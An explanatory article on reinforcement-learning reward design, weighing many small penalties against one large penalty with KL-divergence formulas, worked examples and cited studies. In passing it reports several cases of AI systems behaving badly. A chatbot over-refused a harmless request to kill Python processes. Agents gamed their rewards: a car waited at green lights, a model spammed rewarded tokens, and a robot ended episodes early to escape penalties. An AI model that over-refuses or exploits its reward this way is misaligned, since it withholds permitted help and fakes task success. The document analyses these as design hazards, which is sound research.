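# Many small penalties or one large penalty in reward design

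## What does it mean to spread a penalty or concentrate it?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. An agent (a robot, a game player, a language model) acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the action, and adjusts to collect higher rewards. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, today usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a minimal example. It reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. One policy it might learn is "on below 70°F, otherwise off".

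Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole episode, such as a delivery round or a conversation, rather than the reward at any single step. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a crowd brings a high immediate reward, but if the battery is low, flying off to recharge may bring a higher return over the mission.

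A reward seldom covers everything people care about. A delivery robot that earns one point per parcel has no reason to keep off lawns or leave doorways clear. The common remedy is to subtract penalties:

r′ = r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ − … − λₙcₙ

Here each cost c measures one unwanted behaviour (say, 1 for every lawn the robot crosses), and each λ is a penalty coefficient, which multiplies the cost before it is subtracted. Bista's drone network has a reward of this form, which adds service quality and subtracts weighted costs for energy use, collisions and rule violations. If the energy weight is too high, the drones save their batteries and serve users badly.

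The designer has to decide which behaviours to penalise and by how much. Spreading a penalty means putting small coefficients on many behaviours, while concentrating it means putting a large coefficient on one or a few. The designer then needs to know which does less damage to everything else the agent learns.

### Limits, KL divergence and group scores

A penalty puts a price on a behaviour. The main alternative is to set a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent moves between states by taking actions, earns rewards and runs up costs, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return among those that keep every expected cost under its limit:

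maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

where π is the policy, J its expected return, Cᵢ its expected total of cost i, and dᵢ the limit. Bista prefers limits for safety because a price can always be worth paying: an agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Limits have a gap of their own. As *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the limit applies to an average, so a policy can respect it and still take isolated unsafe actions. Prices and limits meet in the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty coefficient that training raises while a limit is broken and lowers while it is kept.

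Researchers mostly measure how much a policy has changed using the KL divergence between two probability distributions P and Q, which is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a chatbot used to refuse one request in ten and now refuses half. The divergence of the new behaviour from the old is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping old and new gives 0.37, which is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one.

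KL divergence is also used in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward, and the policy starts from a model that already writes well. To keep the policy from drifting too far, developers reduce the reward by β times the policy's KL divergence from a frozen reference policy, usually the starting model. Lambert describes this term as part of most such training in 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the optimal policy is the reference policy tilted toward high-reward responses. A larger β means a smaller tilt, so two penalty designs are comparable only if β is the same in both.

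The last piece is group-relative advantage. The training method GRPO, which according to *OR Else* (2026) first appeared in DeepSeekMath and later ran at larger scale in DeepSeek-R1, has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the advantage of attempt i is

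Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

Because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, penalties with equal coefficients can exert unequal pressure in training. Suppose four correct answers to a maths problem each earn 1 point, but one runs too long and loses 0.1. The advantages are about +0.58 for the three short answers and −1.73 for the long one. Raising the penalty to 0.5 leaves these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. The size of the coefficient therefore has no effect within such a group. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that when a length penalty was used with GRPO, groups of uniformly correct answers had such small standard deviations that the division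 magnified the penalty. Answers shortened very fast, and training came to prioritise brevity over accuracy, so the researchers abandoned the method.

### What counts as distortion

A penalty is supposed to change the policy. Distortion is any change beyond the intended drop in the penalised behaviour, and there are three reasonable ways to measure it.

One is the return lost on the task itself, leaving the penalties out of the count: how many fewer parcels the robot delivers.

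Another measure is the KL divergence from the policy that the same training would have produced without the penalties. The KL term in language-model training instead measures divergence from the reference policy. Finding the policy without penalties takes a second training run. The divergence from it also includes the change the designer wanted. If a penalty reduces a chatbot's rate of some kind of bad answer from 20% to 5%, the divergence is at least 0.09 nats even if nothing else changes, so only the excess over that minimum is distortion.

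The remaining measure is a direct count of changes in behaviour that nobody meant to penalise. Lambert recalls a well-known example from 2023 of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A user asked the chatbot Claude 2.1 how to "kill" all Python processes on a server, and it declined to recommend harming them. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, since the choice of training data and the deployed model's instructions also contribute.

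These measures can give different results for the same penalty. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. One version was rewarded only for finishing the task, while the other was also penalised for destructive commands such as deleting a database. With the penalty, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, a gap well within the variation between runs. The penalty therefore had no measurable effect on task success, though success was so low that there was little to lose, but it came with a large and welcome change in behaviour that it did not target. Some of that change may be due to the small credits that Li and Shi's full recipe also gives for compliant actions.

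### Three ways to hold the total equal

Ten heavy penalties would probably distort a policy more than one light one, so a fair comparison has to hold the total fixed and vary only how the designer divides it. But "the total" can mean several things.

In the simplest reading, spreading a penalty means splitting its coefficient among several penalties while keeping the sum the same, so that one penalty of 1 becomes ten of 0.1. This reading is weak because coefficients depend on units. If a lawn crossing is measured in metres instead of counted as one incident, the same coefficient gives a much heavier penalty.

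Matching the expected penalty under the starting policy avoids this. For each design, the designer multiplies each coefficient by how often the behaviour occurs before training and adds up the results, then sets the coefficients so that the two totals are equal. This works well for a language model, which starts out competent, but less well for a robot that learns from scratch, because its starting policy is random and its early crash rate is a poor guide to the behaviour that training will have to suppress.

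The reading closest to what a designer wants is that two designs count as equal if they leave the same rate of bad behaviour after training. The designer tunes both until the rates match, then compares their drawbacks. This takes many training runs, and the designer must decide how many lawn crossings are as bad as one blocked doorway.

A small calculation shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the delivery robot starts out crossing 16 lawns and blocking 4 doorways a day, and earns one point per delivery. Avoiding x lawn crossings a day means making x²/2 fewer deliveries, and avoiding y blocked doorways means making y²/4 fewer, so each additional incident avoided loses more deliveries than the last. If the penalty is λ points per incident, the robot scores highest by avoiding incidents until avoiding the next one would lose more than λ points in deliveries. It therefore avoids x = λ lawn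 crossings and y = 2λ blocked doorways a day.

The spread design charges 1 point for each kind of incident. The robot avoids one lawn crossing and two blocked doorways, 17 incidents remain, and it loses 1.5 deliveries a day. The concentrated design puts everything on lawns:

| What the two designs have in common | Lawn coefficient | Incidents left per day | Deliveries lost per day | Design that loses fewer deliveries |
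|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of coefficients (2) | 2 | 18 | 2.0 | Spread |
| Expected penalty at the start (20 points a day) | 1.25 | 18.75 | 0.8 | Concentrated |
| Incidents left after training (17) | 3 | 17 | 4.5 | Spread |

The concentrated design does better in the middle row because lawn crossings are so frequent that a modest coefficient uses up all 20 points. However, it avoids only 1.25 incidents, while the spread design avoids three. Its advantage also depends on which behaviour is penalised. If the 20 points are all put on doorways instead, the coefficient is 5, and the robot stops blocking doorways altogether but loses 4 deliveries a day, which makes the spread design better.

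The bottom row also depends on the assumption that each further crossing avoided loses the robot more deliveries than the one before. Suppose instead that the robot can keep off lawns only by taking a long detour, which ends all 16 crossings but loses 20 deliveries. With a coefficient of 1, the detour would save only 16 points in penalties, so the robot stays on the grass. At 2 it would save 32, so the robot takes the detour. When avoidance is all-or-nothing like this, a small penalty may not change the behaviour at all.

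### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to hold the total penalty fixed, in any of these senses, and vary only how widely the penalties are spread. There is partial evidence of several kinds.

Many papers vary a single coefficient, which shows what happens as one penalty grows but not what would happen if the designer moved some of its weight elsewhere. *ExpThink* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly by cutting the reward for correct but long answers. When these answers earned nothing, the same as wrong ones, the model wrote very short and mostly wrong answers on the harder tests, and its accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 was 43.6%. When they earned 0.3, its accuracy was 70.4%. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), a penalty of 0.1 in the code-related part of the reward gave steadier training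 than one of 0.5, which produced a spike in accuracy and then a sharp fall. The two runs started from different models, so the coefficient may not fully explain the difference.

Ablations take one term out of a reward that has several. *ATLAS* (2026) did this for a model that reasons about images, trained with a reward for correct formatting, a penalty for length, and a penalty for "spamming" special tokens that themselves earned reward. With all of these terms, the model scored 51.3 on BLINK, a test of visual reasoning. It scored 50.0 without the format reward, 49.2 without the length penalty, and 47.0 without the spam penalty, as it began producing up to 18.7 of the special tokens per answer. Every term helped, which is some evidence that several penalties can coexist without harm. But removing a term reduces both the number of terms and their combined size, and an ablation cannot separate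 the two effects.

Other comparisons change the form of the penalty. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) trained agents to collect data and then reach assigned end positions. The agents needed 105.8 steps on average with one large penalty for failure, 27.8 without it, and 18.1 with a Lagrangian penalty. The large lump-sum penalty did much worse, but the designs differ in more than how concentrated the penalties are.

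The driving study *CaRL* (2025) points the other way. Under an earlier reward that summed many terms, the car sometimes learned to wait at green lights because doing so earned a large return. A much simpler reward, in which serious infractions just end the episode, gave the policy fewer ways to exploit it. Most terms in the older kind of reward give the car credit for matching a desired speed, position or heading, so the case is more about the number of terms in general than about penalties.

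Even if a clean test showed that spread penalties beat a concentrated one under one learning algorithm, the result might not hold under another, so it would need repeating before anyone relied on it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) compared thousands of reward functions in a small grid world where an agent has to drink before it can eat. They ranked the functions by how well the trained agents did at the real task, then changed the learning algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked them again. The rankings were largely uncorrelated. Even among 30 experienced practitioners who designed rewards for this simple world, 53% wrote one whose best policy was not the behaviour they intended.

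## How far does a penalty move the best policy?

If training finds the best policy for whatever reward the designer wrote, and every detector of bad behaviour is accurate, the designer can calculate the effect of a penalty. The easiest case is a language model trained with a KL term, because the best policy has an exact formula, from which the designer can work out how any combination of penalties changes it. Without a KL term, the best policy stays the same until the penalty reaches some threshold, then changes abruptly.

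### The reweighting formula

Let J(π) be what training maximises before anyone adds penalties, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises it. For a response y with reward r(y), it is

π₀(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

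Each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Statistical physicists call the result a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

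Now let C(y) = λ₁c₁(y) + … + λₙcₙ(y) be the total penalty on response y. Replacing r with r − C adds one more factor:

π_C(y) = π₀(y) · exp(−C(y)/β) / Z_C

The best policy with penalties is the best policy without them, reweighted by exp(−C/β) and renormalised. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* for a model trained on a reward and a safety score, and extend it to several safety scores. Because the factors multiply, a developer can train for reward and safety in either order, and the ideal result is the same. The proof works only for the usual direction of the KL term, from the trained policy to the reference.

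Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in half its replies. A penalty of β on flattery multiplies the probability of each flattering reply by 1/e, or about 0.37, before renormalising. After renormalising, the share of flattering replies falls from 50% to 27%. The relative odds within the flattering replies and within the rest don't change. Only the ratio of the penalty to β matters, so a penalty of 1 point has a large effect when β is 0.1 and a small one when β is 10.

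Real training only approximates this optimum, but the approximation can be good enough to be useful. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used the formula to choose safety coefficients before training, based on responses from the starting model. They report that the formula effectively predicted the trained models' safety gains.

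### What the change costs

Solving the formula for π₀ for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π₀(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this back into the objective, the reference policy cancels out, and for any policy π

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The divergence is zero when π is π₀ itself, so moving from π₀ to any other policy loses exactly

J(π₀) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π₀)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains this short proof, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lists the identity as a standard fact. A designer who adds penalties therefore loses β times the KL divergence of the penalised optimum from the unpenalised one. If that divergence is 0.65 nats and β is 0.1, the loss is 0.065 points. This figure combines reward and closeness to the reference policy, so the loss of reward alone can be somewhat larger or smaller. For an agent that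 takes many actions in a row, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves the same identity with the divergence summed over the agent's steps.

The sacrifice is always smaller than the reduction in expected penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gain in expected reward from this kind of training depends only on the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. For penalties, this means the expected penalty falls by β · KL(π_C‖π₀) + β · KL(π₀‖π_C). The sacrifice is the first term. When penalties are small, the two terms are nearly equal, so the sacrifice is about half the reduction.

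The reweighted policy π_C is also the closest to π₀ among all policies that reduce the penalised behaviours by the same amounts. A closer one would have a higher penalised score, so π_C would not be the optimum. A perfect learner therefore causes no distortion in the strict sense, which counts only divergence beyond the minimum needed for the intended drop. The choice between spread and concentrated penalties still matters, because it determines how large a change the designer is asking for and how much divergence that change requires.

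Some evidence suggests that divergence in nats tracks damage people would care about. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model's divergence from its base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much it forgets of its earlier abilities. On a toy task using handwritten digits, reinforcement learning and ordinary supervised training fell on the same curve of forgetting against divergence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related bound on the loss on earlier tasks in terms of divergence from the old policy. This evidence is indirect because both papers measure divergence from the model before the new training, whereas the sacrifice depends on divergence from the unpenalised optimum.

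### Small penalties and the variance rule

A penalty that falls equally on every response changes nothing, because renormalising cancels it. What moves the policy is the difference in penalty between one response and another, and for small penalties the divergence depends on the variance of the total penalty under π₀:

KL(π_C‖π₀) ≈ Var(C) / (2β²)

*BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives this from an exact result that holds for any reward. As the strength of the reweighting increases from zero to its full value, the divergence grows at a rate equal to the current strength times the current variance. If the variance hardly changes along the way, integrating this rate gives half the variance times the square of the full strength. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) has the same integral.

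Spreading a penalty over several behaviours moves the best policy less because the divergence depends on the square of each coefficient. Suppose a designer has a fixed sum of coefficients, Λ, and N behaviours that are equally common and occur independently of one another. Let v be the variance of each cost. Putting the whole sum on one behaviour gives a total variance of Λ²v. Giving each behaviour Λ/N gives N · (Λ/N)² · v, which is Λ²v/N. Spreading the penalty over ten behaviours therefore cuts both the divergence and the sacrifice to a tenth.

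The saving disappears if the ten behaviours are really one. A designer might penalise "flattery", "sycophancy" and "excessive praise" with three detectors that all respond to the same sentences. The three small penalties then land together on the same replies and add up to the original large one. In general, if every pair of behaviours has correlation ρ, the variance is

Λ²v · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

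With ten behaviours and a correlation of 0.3, spreading the penalty cuts the divergence to 37% of the concentrated figure, compared with 10% if the behaviours were uncorrelated. Adding more behaviours with the same correlation can never bring it below 30%. Negative correlation reduces the divergence further than no correlation would. If every reply is either too formal or too casual, and both faults carry the same penalty, then every reply loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. The divergence is zero, but neither fault becomes less common.

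Huang and colleagues generalise this result to any number of safety scores with unequal coefficients, replacing the single variance with the covariance matrix of the scores. This matrix also determines how much a penalty on one behaviour reduces another. When two faults tend to appear in the same replies, penalising either reduces both. They also prove that the best set of coefficients is unique if no weighted combination of the scores is constant across all the responses to each prompt. Duplicate labels do not meet this condition, and the policy is the same however a coefficient is divided among them.

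The variance in these formulas is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Suppose a chatbot always flatters users who show it their poetry and never flatters anyone else. If half its users are poets, it flatters in half its replies, but whether it flatters never varies among responses to the same prompt. A penalty on flattery then leaves the best policy unchanged, because the formula can only reweight responses that the unpenalised policy already gives. Two behaviours that look independent across a whole dataset may also be tightly linked within each prompt, and the formulas depend on the link within prompts.

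Real training runs show a pattern consistent with the variance rule. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The theory predicts this for small changes, because the gain is proportional to the strength of the reweighting, while the divergence is proportional to the square of that strength. For penalties, this means the first reductions in a bad behaviour require little divergence from the starting model, and each further reduction of the same size requires more.

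### Large penalties and the cost of a ban

Once a behaviour has almost disappeared, raising the penalty coefficient has little further effect on the policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the coefficient rises, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. If the cost is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, that variance is q(1 − q), where q is the behaviour's frequency. The variance is 0.25 when q is one half but less than 0.007 when q is 0.7%, so the same small increase in the coefficient lowers the expected cost by about 1/36 as much.

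In the limit, the penalty amounts to a ban. Korbak and colleagues describe the case of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. The ideal policy gives every response with a curse a probability of zero, and all other responses keep their relative odds. If the behaviour had frequency p, the remaining responses had a total probability of 1 − p, and scaling them up to fill the gap gives a divergence of

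KL = −ln(1 − p)

Banning something that occurs in 1% of responses moves the best policy by about 0.01 nats, and banning something that occurs in 10% moves it by about 0.11. At 50% the shift is 0.69 nats, and at 99% it is 4.6. The shift does not depend on the penalty coefficient, which can be as large as the designer likes, so even a heavy penalty on something rare moves the policy very little.

"Rare" has to mean rare for each prompt. Suppose a model helps with dangerous requests 99% of the time, but only 1% of requests are dangerous. Eliminating that help shifts the policy by 4.6 nats on each dangerous request, where the model has to change almost all its answers, and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The average shift is 0.046 nats. The designer may want exactly this change, but estimating it from the overall rate of dangerous answers, which is just under 1%, gives only 0.01 nats, too low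 by a factor of more than four.

Bans also carry a practical risk. A policy that avoids the behaviour completely must diverge from the base model by at least −ln(1 − p), and a real network may not be able to represent the policy that achieves this minimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses training in which an output is either valid or invalid. When β is very small, any advantage in validity outweighs closeness to the base model. The networks with the highest validity tend to be those that repeat a few safe outputs, so training moves towards them instead of the ideal filtered model. This prediction is qualitative, but the argument also applies to heavy penalties, because multiplying a penalty by ten gives it the same weight against the KL term as dividing β by ten. If training collapses in this way, banning a rare behaviour may move the policy far more than 0.01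 nats from the base model.

### Ten behaviours and a total of 5β

The small and large limits pull in opposite directions, so it helps to work through a case in between. Imagine a chatbot with ten independent bad habits, each present in half its replies, so that the average reply contains five of them. The designer has a total coefficient of 5β to hand out. For one habit with frequency p and coefficient λ, the new frequency q and the divergence are

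q = p·exp(−λ/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λ/β))

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

When habits are independent, their divergences add together. The figures in the table are calculated from these two formulas, not measured on trained models. The last two rows compare designs that leave the same number of bad habits, without holding the total fixed.

| Penalties | New frequency of each penalised habit | Habits avoided per reply | Divergence (nats) |
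|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5β on each of ten habits of frequency 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| 5β on one habit of frequency 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 5β on one habit of frequency 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.1β on each of ten habits of frequency 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| A ban on five of the ten habits | 0 | 2.5 | 3.47 |

With a total penalty of 5β, many small penalties move the best policy less than half as far as one large penalty on a common habit, and they avoid more than twice as many incidents. The variance rule overstates the difference in distance, predicting a factor of ten. It is accurate for the small penalties, where it gives 0.31 nats, but for the large penalty it gives 3.1 nats, almost five times the true figure. The large penalty nearly eliminates the habit, so most of its coefficient has little effect.

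Because of this waste, the comparison reverses at a total of about 7.7β. As the total rises, the concentrated design's effect on the policy levels off at 0.69 nats, while the spread design keeps moving the policy further because it has ten habits to suppress. At 50β, the spread design moves the policy about 6.5 nats and the concentrated design still moves it 0.69. The spread design also achieves far more by then, since it has almost eliminated all ten habits and the concentrated design has eliminated one. A comparison at a fixed sum of coefficients can therefore favour either design, depending on the sum.

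The row for the rare habit shows that the sum of the coefficients can be misleading. A coefficient of 5β on something that occurs in 1% of replies moves the best policy by only 0.01 nats, but it also prevents only one incident in every hundred replies. That is about 0.97 nats per incident avoided, compared with 0.25 for the spread design and 1.3 for the concentrated penalty on a common habit. This is worthwhile if the rare behaviour is much worse than the common ones, but not if all the incidents are equally bad. Matching the designs by expected penalty before training does not help, because the rare habit would then need a coefficient of 250β and the policy would still move by only about 0.01 nats.

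Halving the frequency of all ten bad habits leaves an average of 2.5 per reply, and so does eliminating five of them, but elimination moves the policy more than two and a half times as far. Reducing one habit from 50% to 25% moves the policy 0.13 nats, and eliminating the remaining 25% moves it another 0.56.

This result does not depend on the behaviours being equally common or independent. Chittepu and colleagues show that the best policy under a limit on expected cost is the reweighted policy with the right coefficient on that cost. If the designer defines the cost as total harm, each behaviour's coefficient should be proportional to the harm done by one incident. Ten equally bad behaviours should get equal coefficients, whatever their frequencies, and one that is a hundred times worse should get a coefficient a hundred times larger. Any other division reaches the same total harm at an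 equal or greater sacrifice. The argument applies only if the designer can weigh one harm against another and cares about the average, so it does not cover a requirement that some behaviour must never occur.

### Without a KL term

Researchers often leave out the KL term when training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows other recent work in setting β to zero, and four of the seven training methods in a comparison by Zhou and colleagues have no KL term.

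The return of a policy is then linear in how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out. To get the return, multiply each visit frequency, discounted for delay, by the reward for that situation and action, and add up the products. Subtracting a penalty with coefficient λ turns the score of each policy into a straight line in λ:

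score(π) = R(π) − λ·C(π)

where R is the policy's return before penalties and C is its expected cost. The best policy is the one whose line is highest. As λ rises, that policy stays the best until another line crosses above it, and then the optimum switches all at once. Between a policy A and a cleaner policy B, the switch happens at

λ = (R(A) − R(B)) / (C(A) − C(B))

The delivery robot's long detour loses 20 deliveries and avoids 16 lawn crossings, so the threshold is 20/16, or 1.25 points per crossing. At a penalty of 1.24 the robot keeps crossing the lawn, and at 1.26 it takes the detour every day. A robot with many routes of gradually increasing length would have many thresholds close together, so its behaviour would seem to change smoothly as the penalty increased.

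Penalties that are each too small to change the best policy can change it together only if they fall on the same course of action. Suppose a shortcut through a garden is worth 1 point to a robot, and taking it means crossing a lawn, trampling a flower bed and frightening a dog. A penalty of 0.4 on any one of these leaves the shortcut worthwhile, but penalties of 0.4 on all three add up to 1.2, so the robot takes the road instead. If the three offences belong to three different shortcuts, each worth 1 point, the same penalties don't change the robot's route, while a single penalty of 1.2 would make it avoid one of the shortcuts.

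Skalse and colleagues give an example with rewards, in which a robot can clean either the attic and the bedroom or only the kitchen. If the attic is worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, the robot earns more by cleaning the two lower-value rooms, for a total of 2.5 points. Raising the kitchen's value to 3 makes cleaning the kitchen the better choice.

A small penalty can also have a large effect when two actions are already tied. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the best achievable score changes smoothly with the reward, moving by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the reward, where γ is the discount factor. The best policy, however, can change abruptly. If it divides its choices evenly among four equally good actions, the slightest advantage for one of them raises that action's probability from one quarter to one. Ties are common in language, where many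 answers can be equally correct. Xu argues that this is why a tiny length penalty can make a model much more concise, and why training can produce abrupt, unintended changes. Many small penalties break many ties, so together they may change a policy's style a lot even if none of them reduces its score on the task.

Korbak and colleagues point out that for a language model, the optimum without a KL term puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, or shares it among several if they tie. A penalty on a behaviour that the top response does not contain has no effect on this optimum, however large the penalty is. If the top response does contain the behaviour, the penalty has no effect until it exceeds the difference in reward between that response and the best one without the behaviour. KL divergence is not a useful measure of how far the policy then moves, because the new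 response had zero probability under the old policy, which makes the divergence infinite. The loss in task reward is still a sensible measure, and it can never exceed the reduction in penalties.

The KL term makes such a jump gradual. Suppose the robot's reference policy takes the short route and the detour equally often. With β = 4 points, the best policy takes the detour on 27% of days at a coefficient of 1, 50% at 1.25 and 73% at 1.5. With β = 0.4, the figures are close to 0%, 50% and 100%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows a similar smoothing in a model of the training process itself, where the checker that supplies the reward makes mistakes. Without a KL term, the share of bad answers goes to zero or one, depending on the checker's quality. With any β above zero, it settles at a single value in between, though that value may be close to zero or one if β is very small.

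Training without a KL term seldom reaches its theoretical optimum, partly because common algorithms limit how far each update can move the policy and partly because developers stop after a fixed number of steps. Partway through training, the policy still produces somewhat varied responses, and a penalty below the threshold can temporarily change how likely each one is. The threshold determines whether the penalty changes the optimal policy, but a short run may end long before training reaches that optimum.

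## When do penalties make an agent stop doing its task?

An agent can avoid every penalty for doing its task badly by not doing the task. Whether this increases its total reward depends on the penalties it can't avoid while working, and even small ones add up over a long episode.

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery, which takes 150 steps. At every step the designer subtracts 0.02 points for each of five things: energy use, noise, wheel wear, jerky steering and taking up space on the pavement. Each penalty removes 3 points over the trip, so all five remove 15 and a completed delivery scores −5. If the simulator ends the episode whenever the robot tips over, a robot that tips over after five steps scores −0.5, so tipping over is the better policy. With only three of the penalties, delivering would still be better, scoring 1 against −0.3 for tipping over. With four, delivering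 would score −2 and tipping over −0.4, so tipping over would be better.

Discounting makes ending the trip early more attractive, because the penalties start at once and the reward comes last. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 10-point reward is worth about 2.2 at the start of the trip, while the five penalties still total about 7.8. The reward then outweighs only one of the five.

Splitting a penalty into smaller ones makes no difference here. A single energy penalty of 0.1 per step has the same effect as five of 0.02 if the robot cannot deliver without incurring them. A 50-point penalty for crossing a lawn, on the other hand, does not reduce the reward of a robot that can keep to the road. Long lists of small penalties are risky mainly because they tend to include some that any working robot must incur. If those unavoidable penalties exceed the reward for the task, the agent can fall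 into the inaction trap, where it avoids penalties by no longer attempting the task.

Group-relative training cancels some of these penalties. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), language models lose 0.05 points for each turn in which they speak. Every candidate response in a group loses the same amount, so this penalty disappears when the group's average is subtracted and has no effect on learning. A penalty of 0.10 for an invalid request does affect learning, because only some candidates contain such a request.

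### Keeping the reward above zero

Robotics researchers often discourage agents from ending an episode early by adding a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends. A bonus of 0.1 per step would cancel the delivery robot's five penalties, so delivering would score 10 and falling over would score 0.

But the bonus creates a new problem if the robot can avoid the penalties by standing still. An idle robot would collect 100 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps. A survival bonus is safer when the task gives a reward at every step. In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to climb, leap and crawl, rewarding it at each step for its speed in the commanded direction. They added a bonus of 0.5 per step and replaced any negative total with zero. When all episodes last equally long, walking and standing still earn the same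 bonus, so the reward for speed determines which scores higher.

Clipping replaces negative totals with zero, so the robot never gains by ending an episode to escape a negative score. It also limits how much penalties can lower the reward. If a step earns 0.3 points for the task and incurs 0.5 in penalties, the total is already clipped to zero, and further bad behaviour in that step doesn't reduce it. Many small penalties can together push the total below zero, and then small changes in any of them don't affect the reward.

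### Cutting future reward instead of subtracting points

SoloParkour enforces most of its safety limits with a different method, which Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations". Breaking a limit subtracts no points. Instead, the learning algorithm treats the episode as if it had ended with some probability δ, although the robot carries on moving. In expectation, this multiplies the reward for the current step and all later steps by 1 − δ:

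return = Σₜ [γ(1 − δ₀) · γ(1 − δ₁) · … · γ(1 − δₜ)] · rₜ

The robot therefore loses more from a violation when it expects more future reward. With δ = 0.25, a robot that expects 80 more points loses 20, and one that expects 8 loses 2. After ten such violations in a row, only about 6% of the later reward counts. If rewards are never negative, no policy can score below zero, so the robot gains nothing by ending early.

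The method also prevents penalties from adding up across behaviours. Each limit has its own termination probability, which grows with the size of the violation up to a maximum, and δ is the largest of these probabilities, not their sum. Breaking five limits at once therefore gives the same δ as breaking only the worst of them. This allowed Chane-Sane and colleagues to impose more than 60 limits on a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, covering joint torques, speeds, collisions and walking style.

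The strictness of the limits made a large difference. When every violation ended all future reward with certainty, the robot learned nothing and scored 0. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that a robot at the start of training is always breaking some limit, so it never receives any reward to learn from. In their successful version, only body or knee collisions and excessive foot forces could end future reward with certainty. For the other limits, the maximum probability rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. This robot scored 682.9 on average over four training runs and broke its torque limits 0.5% of the time. A rival method for constrained learning scored 593.2 and broke them 8% of the time. Combining a few strict limits with many mild ones therefore worked better than making every limit strict, though the two designs also differ greatly in how much they penalize the robot overall.

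Even the successful robot climbed stairs sideways in only 42.5% of trials, and it often did not try. When the researchers made following the speed command one of the limits, so that standing still counted as a violation, success rose to 85%. The share of time the robot spent above the torque limits on those stairs also rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

Combining this method with ordinary small penalties causes a further problem. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out that the cut applies to penalties as well as rewards. If a step earns a task reward r⁺ and incurs a penalty λψ, where ψ might be the power used, the robot receives

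(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ) = (1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ

Breaking a limit therefore reduces the penalty, often when the penalty is most needed. A robot that exceeds its torque limit usually draws more power, so its power penalty is reduced just when it uses the most power. It may benefit both from any help the violation gives with the task and from the smaller penalty. When δ reaches 1, the penalty disappears.

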